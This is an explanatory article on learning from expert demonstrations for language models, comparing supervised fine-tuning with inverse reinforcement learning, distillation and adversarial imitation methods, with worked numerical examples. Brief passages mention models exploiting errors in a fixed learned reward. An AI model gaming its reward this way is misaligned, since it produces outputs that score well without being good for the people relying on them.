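# Learning a reward from demonstrations or imitating them directly: when the reward is worth its cost

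## Two ways to learn from an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recorded examples of an expert at work. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Many people can drive well or answer a question helpfully, but few could write down a formula for either. There are two main methods. One trains a system to copy the expert's behaviour. The other, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses the behaviour to infer a numerical score that the expert seems to be pursuing, then trains a system to score well. IRL takes more computation and more design choices than copying, so choosing it needs more justification.

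Much of the early work concerned robots and vehicles. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Developers now face the same choice between copying experts and inferring their preferences with language models, which they train partly on answers that experts wrote.

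### Answering a question as a series of decisions

Suppose a developer wants a language model to answer questions well and has a few thousand questions, each with an expert's answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair. A student asks how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The expert advises a polite acknowledgement and a reasonable explanation, and adds a short draft that promises a new date. Such a pair is a demonstration, a record of what the expert did. The expert is usually a person, but can also be a larger model whose answers are good enough to copy.

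The developer trains a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments from which it builds text. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The transition, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, appends the chosen token. If the state is the student's question and the policy picks "You", the new state is the question followed by "You". The process stops when the policy picks an end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one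 can equally treat the complete answer as a single action.

These transitions are known and deterministic, which is unusual. A robot's wheel may slip and other drivers may do anything, but appending a token always has the same result. A good part of the classical case for IRL comes from environments that are uncertain or that change, and plain text generation has no counterpart to the slipping wheel. (A model that browses the web or runs programs is closer to the robot's position, since nobody knows in advance what a page will return.)

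A rollout is an answer that the policy under training produces itself, as opposed to one the expert wrote. A reward is a function that scores actions or whole answers. The return of a rollout is its total reward, often with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning generates rollouts, scores them, and shifts probability towards those with high returns. For language models the score usually arrives once, after the last token, so with γ = 1 the return is just the score of the answer, written r(x, y) for question x and answer y. Sun and van der Schaar point out that γ already carries a preference about length. At γ = 1 a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300. At γ = 0.999, a final score of 1 is worth about 0.74 after 300 tokens and about 0.05 after 3,000.

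Text generation has no built-in reward. No rule scores a reply to a student the way the rules of chess decide who won. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes the main substitutes in current use. Developers fit reward models to human judgements of which answer is better, or they use verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is correct. Recent reasoning systems rely on verifiers because a model trained against a fixed learned reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. But no program can check whether advice about a professor's email is good, and comparisons take extra human labour, so the developer may have only the demonstrations.

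### The two routes side by side

Direct imitation learns a policy straight from demonstrations. Robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning, and language-model developers call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training makes the expert's answers as probable as possible under the policy π by maximising the average of log π(y | x) over the recorded pairs of question x and expert answer y. At each position in the answer, training raises the probability of the token the expert used, given the question and the expert's preceding tokens. The model doesn't generate answers or receive scores during training.

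IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most IRL algorithms as a loop of two steps. The first updates the reward according to the algorithm's own criterion, and the second updates the policy to do well on the current reward. The loop repeats until it converges. In the question-answering case, the reward could be a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The first step would then raise the scores of the expert's answers relative to the policy's, and the second would train the policy to get higher scores. The result is a policy and a recovered reward, which may not be the reward the expert was pursuing.

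| | Direct imitation | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Path | demonstrations → policy | demonstrations → reward → policy |
| Training signal for the policy | the expert's next token | a score for an answer |
| Rollouts during training | none | many, in most versions |
| What the developer has afterwards | a policy | a policy and a reward |

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, a preference that applies on any street. The example slightly favours IRL because it assumes that somebody has already given the algorithm information about speed limits and stop signs. A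 cloned policy with the same information might also generalise beyond the expert's streets.

### Training on a reward with a KL penalty

Once a reward exists, developers usually train a language model on it by maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy π produces. The second is the KL penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood after SFT, and the weight β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. A learned reward is most reliable on answers like those used to fit it, and without the penalty, training would lead the policy to strange answers that score well. Zeng and colleagues derive the best policy for a given reward, in which the probability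 of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1, then the answer with the higher reward gets 73 per cent of their combined probability at β = 1 and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 0.1. Nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute this policy exactly, so training approximates it from sampled rollouts.

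Zeng and colleagues formulate IRL as a search for the reward whose best policy, under the same KL-penalised objective, makes the expert's answers most probable. SFT maximises the same probability. The formal difference is that IRL allows only policies that are optimal for some reward in a chosen class. How much that restriction matters depends on how rich the class is.

### Where the case for the reward came from

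Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 1998. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, one motive was scientific, since humans and animals have no visible reward function and an observer might reconstruct one from their behaviour. Another was apprenticeship, where inferring the demonstrator's reward could help in learning the task. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) then characterised the set of rewards that fit a given policy and supplied three algorithms for choosing among them. They argued for learning the reward because it, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ..." as quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

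The main argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi credit this argument to Russell. A slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still describes what the expert wanted, so an engineer can optimise it again under the new conditions. For example, a driver on an icy road still wants to arrive quickly and safely, but should change almost every steering and braking decision.

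Rewards are less reliably succinct than they were in 2000. In the early work they were often short lists of weights on features such as speed or distance, while a reward recovered for a language model can be another large neural network. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) build a reward from only eight measured properties of an answer, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, so that a person can see what it rewards.

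The reward an algorithm returns may also not be the one Ng and Russell praised, which was the true description of the task. That reward is hard to find because, as their own paper notes, a large set of rewards fits any observed policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, since no behaviour can then beat any other. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's even though it may never recover the expert's reward. That is enough for someone who only wants a good imitator, but someone who wants to reuse the reward cannot treat the policy's performance as evidence that the reward is right.

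### Is it worth estimating a reward?

In the subtitle of *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013), Piot, Geist and Pietquin asked whether estimating a reward is worthwhile, a question they said the literature had not really addressed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) outputs a reward, so getting a policy still requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Direct imitation outputs a policy that is ready to use, but that policy is fixed and cannot adapt if the environment's dynamics change. Their answer was partial, as the error bounds they compared favoured direct imitation, while their simulations favoured IRL under some kinds of reward.

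Learning a reward first could be worthwhile in two ways. It might yield a better policy for the task in the demonstrations. Or, even if the policy is no better, the reward might be useful later for purposes the demonstrations never covered. Wiliński and colleagues make this second argument about language models. They write that SFT teaches a model to reproduce expert outputs but leaves no explicit objective that a developer could inspect, use to pick the best of several candidate answers, or optimise further.

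The simplest test of that argument is a request for the expert's quality in fewer words. The expert's reply to the student contains advice, an explanation and a draft email. A user reading on a phone wants two sentences, and none of the demonstrations looks like that. The natural tool is a length penalty, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines as a term added to the reward to keep responses shorter. In its plainest version the policy trains on

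r(x, y) − λ|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and λ is the price of each one. Developers already use more elaborate versions on top of verifiers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes one that compares successful rollouts for the same problem. It sets a reference length from the successful ones and deducts reward from those that overshoot it, up to a fixed maximum. It applies only where a large enough share of the rollouts succeed.

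A recovered reward might depend on how long the expert's answers were, whereas a verifier's judgement of a correct answer does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recovered reward gives the full 80-token reply a score of 5, a good 30-token reply a 4, and a curt 8-token reply ("just say you were busy") a 1. Any per-token penalty λ between about 0.02 and 0.136 then selects the good short reply, which is what the user wanted. But if the expert's answers were all long, the algorithm might treat length as part of what made them good and score the 30-token reply only 1.2. No value of λ would then select that reply, because the long reply wins when λ is low and the curt one wins when it is higher. Both rewards rank long answers like the expert's first, so the demonstrations alone might not reveal which reward the developer has.

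Direct imitation provides no score from which to subtract a length penalty, but the developer can still encourage shorter answers by collecting shorter demonstrations or keeping only the shortest existing ones. The developer can also start from the imitated policy and train on the length penalty alone, with a KL term to keep the policy close to the expert's style. This last option needs no recovered reward, so it is the natural baseline for any claim that the reward made the shorter answers possible.

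## Imitating the policy directly

Written token by token as a loss to minimise, the SFT objective is

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y_t is the expert's t-th token, and y_<t is everything the expert wrote before it. An expert token adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the policy gave it 0.01. Zeng and colleagues point out that the parameters that minimise this loss also minimise the forward KL divergence, KL(π_E, π_θ), where π_E is the expert's policy. This divergence averages over the expert's answers, so it penalises the policy heavily for neglecting something the expert does, but only indirectly for producing things the expert never would.

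SFT takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the demonstrations are fixed text. A single pass through the model gives the loss at every position of an answer, whereas a rollout has to be generated one token at a time. SFT also needs no second model. A developer who uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, typically keeps a reward model, a reference policy and a critic in memory beside the policy. Rollouts alone add a good deal of computation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained with one rollout per prompt and no reward model, and still used about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time. SFT is usually more stable as well because its data stay the same, whereas in reinforcement learning each change to the policy also changes the rollouts it learns from next.

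### How small mistakes compound

During SFT the policy predicts each token from the expert's preceding tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own. Suppose every expert reply to the student opens with an apology and a true reason, but the policy occasionally opens with an invented family emergency. No demonstration continues from that opening, so the training loss never measured what the policy would write next. If the next sentence is also poor, the reply is even further from anything the expert wrote. The same thing happens to a cloned driving policy that drifts towards the edge of the road. A good driver's recordings contain few views from the edge, so they have few examples of steering back.

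Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

T appears twice because there are T occasions for a first mistake, and each one can spoil up to T steps.

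For example, suppose a policy makes one mistake per 1,000 steps along the expert's route, and any mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, at a cost of 1 per step. The expected cost is about 4.9 over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much for twice the distance. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. The bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200, so the expected costs in this example are about half the worst case. On most roads a car can recover from a mistake, but a cloned policy will do so only if it has learned how to steer back.

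### When the length of the task stops mattering

For a long time, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against cloning. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that under certain conditions the error bound does not depend on the length of the task.

Their argument is simplest for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same situation. Let p be the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once in a whole trajectory. If it never departs, it earns what the expert earns. If it does, it loses at most R, the largest possible return. The expected loss is therefore at most pR, however long the trajectory. What remains is to show that p does not grow with length, and for that they assume the following:

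- The class of policies that training can choose from contains the expert's policy.
- Training finds the policy in that class with the lowest log loss, which is the SFT loss.
- The total return lies between 0 and R, and R does not grow with T.
- The complexity of the class does not grow with T. This is usually the case when the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer.

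For a finite class of |Π| policies and n demonstrations, the policy's expected return then falls short of the expert's by at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not contain T, which is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result because their bound takes ε as given. In the ditch example, if ε stays at 0.001, p rises from about 10 per cent at 100 steps to 63 per cent at 1,000. But a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the same parameters, so under the four conditions ε falls as T grows, and p stays constant.

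If the agent receives a reward at every step, R grows with T and the third condition fails. When the other three conditions hold, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy depends on length as follows.

| | Total return bounded | Reward of up to 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert | does not depend on T | grows with T |
| Stochastic expert | does not depend on T | grows with T² in the worst case |

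People who write answers are stochastic experts, because the same person could write many good replies to the student. The lower left cell of the table therefore applies to a developer who scores each complete answer once. The upper bound on the shortfall doesn't depend on the answer's length there, but it shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

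In their experiments, Foster and colleagues trained an expert network and then cloned it with a network of the same design, so that the first condition held. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone did not do noticeably worse when tasks were longer. It did do worse with length on their one language task, which was closing sequences of brackets in the right order. The researchers attributed this to the fourth condition, because the expert network had to become more complex to handle longer sequences.

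The first two conditions are the doubtful ones for real language models. Zeng and colleagues note that training a neural network is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss, and they know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. A model's parameters also may not be able to reproduce a human expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that when they cannot, errors can again grow with length, and that efficient algorithms can only partly prevent this growth.

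*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a single parameter between 0 and 1. In a common context, the expert's tokens are fair coin flips. In a rare context, which has probability 1/T, every token is a 1. Setting the parameter to 0 matches the expert exactly in the common context and fails only in the rare one. But the log loss adds up the rare context's errors over T tokens, which offsets its low probability. The best-scoring parameter is therefore 1, which makes the model wrong in the common context too. Even with unlimited data, the resulting error is about T times the smallest error that any parameter value achieves.

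For simple linear models of this kind, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from T to √T. They also proved that no efficient algorithm whose output must stay in the class can do better in general, assuming that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. The limit applies to any such algorithm, so inferring a reward first would not avoid it, at least if the goal is to match the expert's distribution of answers.

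### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The most direct fix for compounding error is to ask the expert what to do after a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developer first runs an ordinary cloned policy, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert which action would have been right in each. The developer then adds these answers to the original demonstrations, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the process.

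The cost of the best policy found this way is at most J(π_E) + uTε_N, plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest error any single policy in the class achieves on the situations collected, and u is the most one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the ditch example, u is as large as T, so DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. Where an expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows only linearly with T.

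DAgger needs an expert who remains available throughout training. That is reasonable when the expert is a planning program, as it was when Ross and colleagues taught a policy to play Super Mario Bros. It is much less reasonable when the expert is a person answering students' questions, who would have to take over thousands of half-written, slightly wrong replies and supply the next word of each. The extra effort may also bring no benefit. Foster and colleagues proved that, when the policy class contains the expert's policy and all steps share parameters, no method of querying the expert improves on their guarantee for cloning for every class of policies. DAgger can still do better on particular problems. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but the correction afterwards is easy. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while cloning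 needs many demonstrations because it has to learn the first move.

A reward is useful partly because it can score whatever the learner does, including what it does after a mistake. DAgger also gives the learner guidance after a mistake, but without a reward. If compounding error is the developer's only problem with SFT, DAgger may be enough.

### Scoring rollouts with a teacher's probabilities

When the expert is itself a language model, it can answer DAgger's questions automatically. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, explains the usual method. The model in training, called the student, writes a rollout. The expert model, called the teacher, then reads the rollout and computes the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is

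log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is 4.1. If both gave it 0.6, the penalty is zero. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the student less likely to produce the penalised tokens. The average penalty over the student's tokens estimates the reverse KL divergence. It is called "reverse" because forward KL averages over the teacher's tokens.

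This method scores every token, while a verifier gives one score for a whole answer, so the student learns much faster. The post quotes figures from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. A student that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, reached 67.6 per cent after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 74.4 per cent after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation instead. That comparison leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. The original model caught up in seven to ten times fewer training steps because it only had to copy the strategy that reinforcement learning had already found.

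The method has spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers report using it or a similar method. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it in mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and final tuning, and compares the student with the teacher on the student's 16 most likely next tokens.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which a human expert can't provide and a company that sells access to a model may not reveal. Where they are available, they serve partly as a reward, because they score the student's own rollouts and a developer can add the resulting penalty to other terms. LMSYS (2026) describes Miles, a training system that can run distillation alone or combine it with a task reward. In a test of distillation alone, a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning and performed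 as well as before. So a developer who wants shorter answers and already has a concise teacher doesn't need to recover a reward. To get answers shorter than the teacher's, the developer would need another teacher or a length penalty.

### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues removed the need for a separate teacher with self-distillation fine-tuning. The student sees only the question, while the teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees the expert's answer and is told to write its own response. The student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, the base model succeeded 42 per cent of the time without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one. The demonstration contains the right tool call, so this improvement is mostly evidence that the model can use what it reads.

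The trained student's results are more informative because it no longer sees the demonstration. The researchers taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. On direct questions, it got every detail right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for SFT. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it scored 98 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for SFT.

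The gap was wider for a reasoning model trained on medical answers that came without any reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and cut its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, apparently because the model copied the short format of the answers. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent, with outputs of 4,180 tokens. A developer who collects short demonstrations to get short answers could also lose accuracy this way.

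Self-distillation uses the same demonstrations as SFT, but it only works if the model is good enough at learning from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models did better by four and seven points. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to turn a model that doesn't reason step by step into one that does.

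They show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning on the reward log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), where x is the question, y is the answer and c is the demonstration. An answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. This assumes that the model, when given the demonstration, behaves like the best policy for the task. The reward is available only for questions that come with a demonstration.

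The demonstration doesn't have to be a complete answer. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call software tools. The expert in this setting is often a commercial model that hides its reasoning. They gave the teacher copy only a record of the expert's actions, or hints based on it, and added the distillation penalty to a task reward. In some cases this beat SFT on the expert's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning.

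### How much the learner's own rollouts add

These repairs all assume that it helps to train on situations the learner reaches by itself. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested that assumption by distilling teachers with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. They independently varied who wrote the training answers (the student or the teacher), the loss (forward or reverse KL, computed at each token over the whole vocabulary) and the learning rate (low or high).

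The best average accuracy was 72 per cent with the student's own rollouts and 73 per cent with the teacher's. The choice of KL mattered far more, since forward KL gave between 71 and 73 per cent in every configuration while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the low rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the high one, whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers. The student's own rollouts helped on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but that advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning with a verifier.

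Shenfeld and colleagues came to a different conclusion. On their tool-use task, training on answers written by a teacher that was given demonstrations did worse than training on the student's own rollouts. The results might differ because this teacher is given information that the student lacks and its answers may rely on it, while the teacher that Piskorz and colleagues used is given the same question as the student. With a teacher without extra information, a developer should probably try plain distillation with forward KL and a low learning rate before generating student rollouts.

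### Scoring an answer that nobody demonstrated

A cloned policy can assign a probability to any answer, but that probability measures how expected the answer is, not how good. If every demonstration ran to several sentences and a draft email, the policy gives very little probability to stopping after two sentences. The good two-sentence reply for the student reading on a phone may then rank below a mediocre one of the usual length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a more useful quantity, the policy's probability relative to a reference model's, but it trains on comparisons between answers, which plain SFT doesn't have.

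A bad answer can also be highly predictable from the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a student model's attempt at a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, which treats the puzzle as arithmetic and ignores that ice melts. The teacher model, which solves the puzzle correctly, assigns low probability to the tokens where the student's reasoning goes wrong. Those tokens receive large penalties, but the wrong final answer receives none because it follows from the reasoning before it. A reward for complete answers could give this one a low score, if the reward were accurate on answers the expert never gave.

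## Recovering a reward from demonstrations, and what it costs

Demonstrations contain answers but no scores, so an IRL algorithm has to assume how an expert's choices depend on the reward. The usual assumption is that the expert is more likely to give answers with higher reward, with the probabilities set by a fixed formula. Methods that use this assumption differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they need and whether they produce a usable reward.

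### An expert who usually picks the better answer

In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL. Earlier methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, searched for a policy whose average features, such as speed and distance from the kerb, matched the expert's. Many policies can match those averages. Ziebart's group chose the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no habits that the data don't support.

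Zeng and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(x, y), this is equivalent to fitting a simple model of choice:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x, y′))

An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is 2.7 times as likely. The same formula describes an expert who perceives each answer's reward with a random error (from a Gumbel distribution) and picks the answer that looks best, so the model allows for occasional carelessness. The model also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because the expert would now choose at random under that reward, and real demonstrations aren't random.

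Fitting the model means adjusting the weights until the expert's answers are as probable as possible. The gradient of the average log-probability is the expert's average feature minus the policy's average feature:

E_expert[φ] − E_policy[φ]

Suppose the only feature is whether a reply to the student contains a draft email, and the expert includes one in 90 per cent of replies. If half of all possible replies contain a draft, a model with a weight of 0 predicts one in 50 per cent of replies. The gradient is the difference between these rates, 0.4, so the weight rises until the model also predicts 90 per cent, at a weight of about 2.2.

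The data fixes the expert's average, but the policy's average depends on the current weights. In principle, every change to the weights therefore requires solving another reinforcement learning problem to get a new policy. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) find it counter-intuitive that the standard algorithm turns imitating an expert, which ought to be easier than reinforcement learning, into a series of reinforcement learning problems.

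### The same gradient for a language model

For language models the reference policy enters the formula, because the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the gradient from there. The log-probability of an expert answer under that policy is

log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

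where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β) over every possible answer y′. The reference policy's log-probability doesn't depend on the reward, so it drops out of the gradient. Differentiating log Z weights each answer's reward gradient by that answer's share of the sum, which is its probability under π_r. The result is an average over the policy's own answers, and rollouts can estimate it:

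gradient = (1/β) · ( E_expert[∇r(x, y)] − E_rollouts[∇r(x, y′)] )

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∇r is φ, and the update rule is the same as Ziebart's except for the factor 1/β. If the reward is a neural network, each update raises the scores of expert answers and lowers the scores of rollouts. The reward stops changing when the average of ∇r over expert answers equals its average over rollouts.

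The value of β also sets the scale of the recovered reward. If the reference policy gives two kinds of reply equal probability and the expert gives one nine times as often as the other, their fitted rewards differ by 2.2 at β = 1 but by only 0.22 at β = 0.1. A developer who later subtracts a length penalty has to adjust the size of the penalty to that scale.

In practice the algorithm alternates between the reward and the policy:

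```
start with a policy π (usually the SFT model) and a reward model r
repeat:
    draw questions x with expert answers y
    sample a rollout y' from π for each question
    reward step:  adjust r to increase the average of
                  r(x, y) − r(x, y')
    policy step:  adjust π by reinforcement learning to increase
                  E[r(x, y')] − β KL(π, π_ref)
until quality on held-out questions stops rising
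```

This loop saves computation by updating the reward before the reinforcement learning problem is fully solved. It therefore uses rollouts from the current policy instead of the best policy under the current reward, which the derivation requires. The approximation is good if the policy stays close to optimal as the reward changes, which is one reason the relative speed of the reward and policy updates matters so much. Zeng and colleagues' experiments use a coarser schedule of two rounds, each with a reward update and a policy update.

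The reward step also needs a limit, because as written it can always increase the difference between expert answers and rollouts by multiplying every score by a larger number. Zeng and colleagues recommend a logistic loss, −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and less than 0.01 when the expert leads by 5, so widening the lead further gains little. Developers use the same loss to fit reward models to human comparisons, but here the algorithm always counts the expert's answer as better, without anyone comparing the two. If the policy writes a clearer reply to the student than the expert did, the reward step still pushes that reply's score down.

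Cai and colleagues also give a reason, unrelated to compounding errors, for using a reward. A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer, but most expert data contain only the answer. To maximise the probability of that answer exactly, SFT would have to sum the probabilities of every chain that could lead to it, and there are far too many. A reward that depends only on the question and the final answer avoids this sum and lets the policy reason in any way that produces answers like the expert's.

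### Turning a classifier's score into a reward

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, replaces the reward model with a classifier, called the discriminator. Its input is a situation and the action taken in it for a control problem, or a question and an answer for a language model. Half of its training examples come from the expert and half from the current policy, and it outputs D, the probability that an example came from the expert. (Some papers reverse the labels.) The policy trains to produce answers that get a high D, while the discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest answers.

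With enough data and capacity, the best discriminator for a fixed policy is

D(x, y) = π_E(y | x) / (π_E(y | x) + π(y | x))

because that is the fraction of the examples with this answer that came from the expert. Sun and van der Schaar convert the score into a reward by taking the log-odds:

r(x, y) = log D(x, y) − log(1 − D(x, y))

For the best discriminator, this equals log π_E(y | x) − log π(y | x). Its average over the policy's answers is minus the reverse KL divergence, which on-policy distillation also reduces. Unlike distillation, training a discriminator requires only samples from the expert, so the expert can be a person.

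The trouble comes when training succeeds. The table follows two kinds of reply to the student, with invented probabilities.

| | Helpful reply with a draft | Curt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 20% | 0.1% |
| Policy's probability early in training | 5% | 5% |
| Discriminator's output early in training | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Reward early in training | 1.4 | −3.9 |
| Policy's probability at a perfect match | 20% | 0.1% |
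| Discriminator's output at a perfect match | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reward at a perfect match | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, the reward strongly favours the helpful reply. Once the policy matches the expert, both are equally likely to have written any given answer, so the best discriminator outputs one half for every answer and the reward is always zero. A developer who then subtracted a length penalty from this reward would be training on the penalty alone, which they could do without recovering a reward.

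Saving a discriminator from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem. Its scores compare the expert with the policy at that point in training, so they mostly reflect the mistakes the policy was making then. Mistakes the policy had already stopped making, or had not yet begun to make, have little effect on the scores. Cai and colleagues report that their critic could prefer vastly different answers at different training steps.

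### Keeping a reward inside the discriminator

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine's adversarial IRL addresses this by building the policy's probability into the discriminator. The probability is known, so the discriminator has no need to learn it. What it learns is a function f:

D(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / (exp(f(x, y)) + π(y | x))

The log-odds are now f(x, y) − log π(y | x). Training the policy on them means maximising f plus an entropy bonus, and the optimal policy has probabilities proportional to exp(f), as in the maximum-entropy model with f as the reward. When π matches π_E perfectly, D is still one half everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π, and therefore π_E. So f equals log π_E and still varies between replies. It is about −1.6 for the helpful reply in the table and −6.9 for the curt one.

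In control problems Fu, Luo and Levine go a step further. The log-probability of an action mixes how good the action is now with how good a position it leads to, and the second part depends on the environment. They therefore split f into

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state, h estimates how promising a state is, and g is what remains. For a driver, h can absorb the fact that braking early leads to a safer position on this particular road, which leaves g to describe safety itself. The purpose is a reward g that stays valid when the road changes, and the authors tested it on changed environments. Text offers less of an opening for this trick. A state in text already contains every token that led to it, so a reward that depends only on the state can still depend on every earlier action.

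For complete answers, if f can be any function, the perfect result is the expert's log-probability, which a perfect clone would also give. Any difference between the learned reward and the clone must therefore come from imperfect learning. A reward with only a few features can't represent every habit of the expert, so it may generalise better than a clone. A reward network also trains on the policy's bad answers, which SFT never uses. Whether either advantage is large enough to matter is an empirical question.

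Two recent methods for language models keep a plain classifier and change what it compares. In RARO, by Cai and colleagues, the critic receives the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and must either pick out the expert's or declare a tie. It earns 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for a tie. In one experiment, they tried 0.52, 0.55 and 0.60 for that amount. At 0.55, a tie earns more on average than a guess whenever the critic's chance of being right is below 55 per cent. When the answers are equally good, the critic can report a tie instead of choosing at random, which gives the policy a steady reward instead of a noisy one. The trained critic can also compare two of the model's own answers, so it has some use after training.

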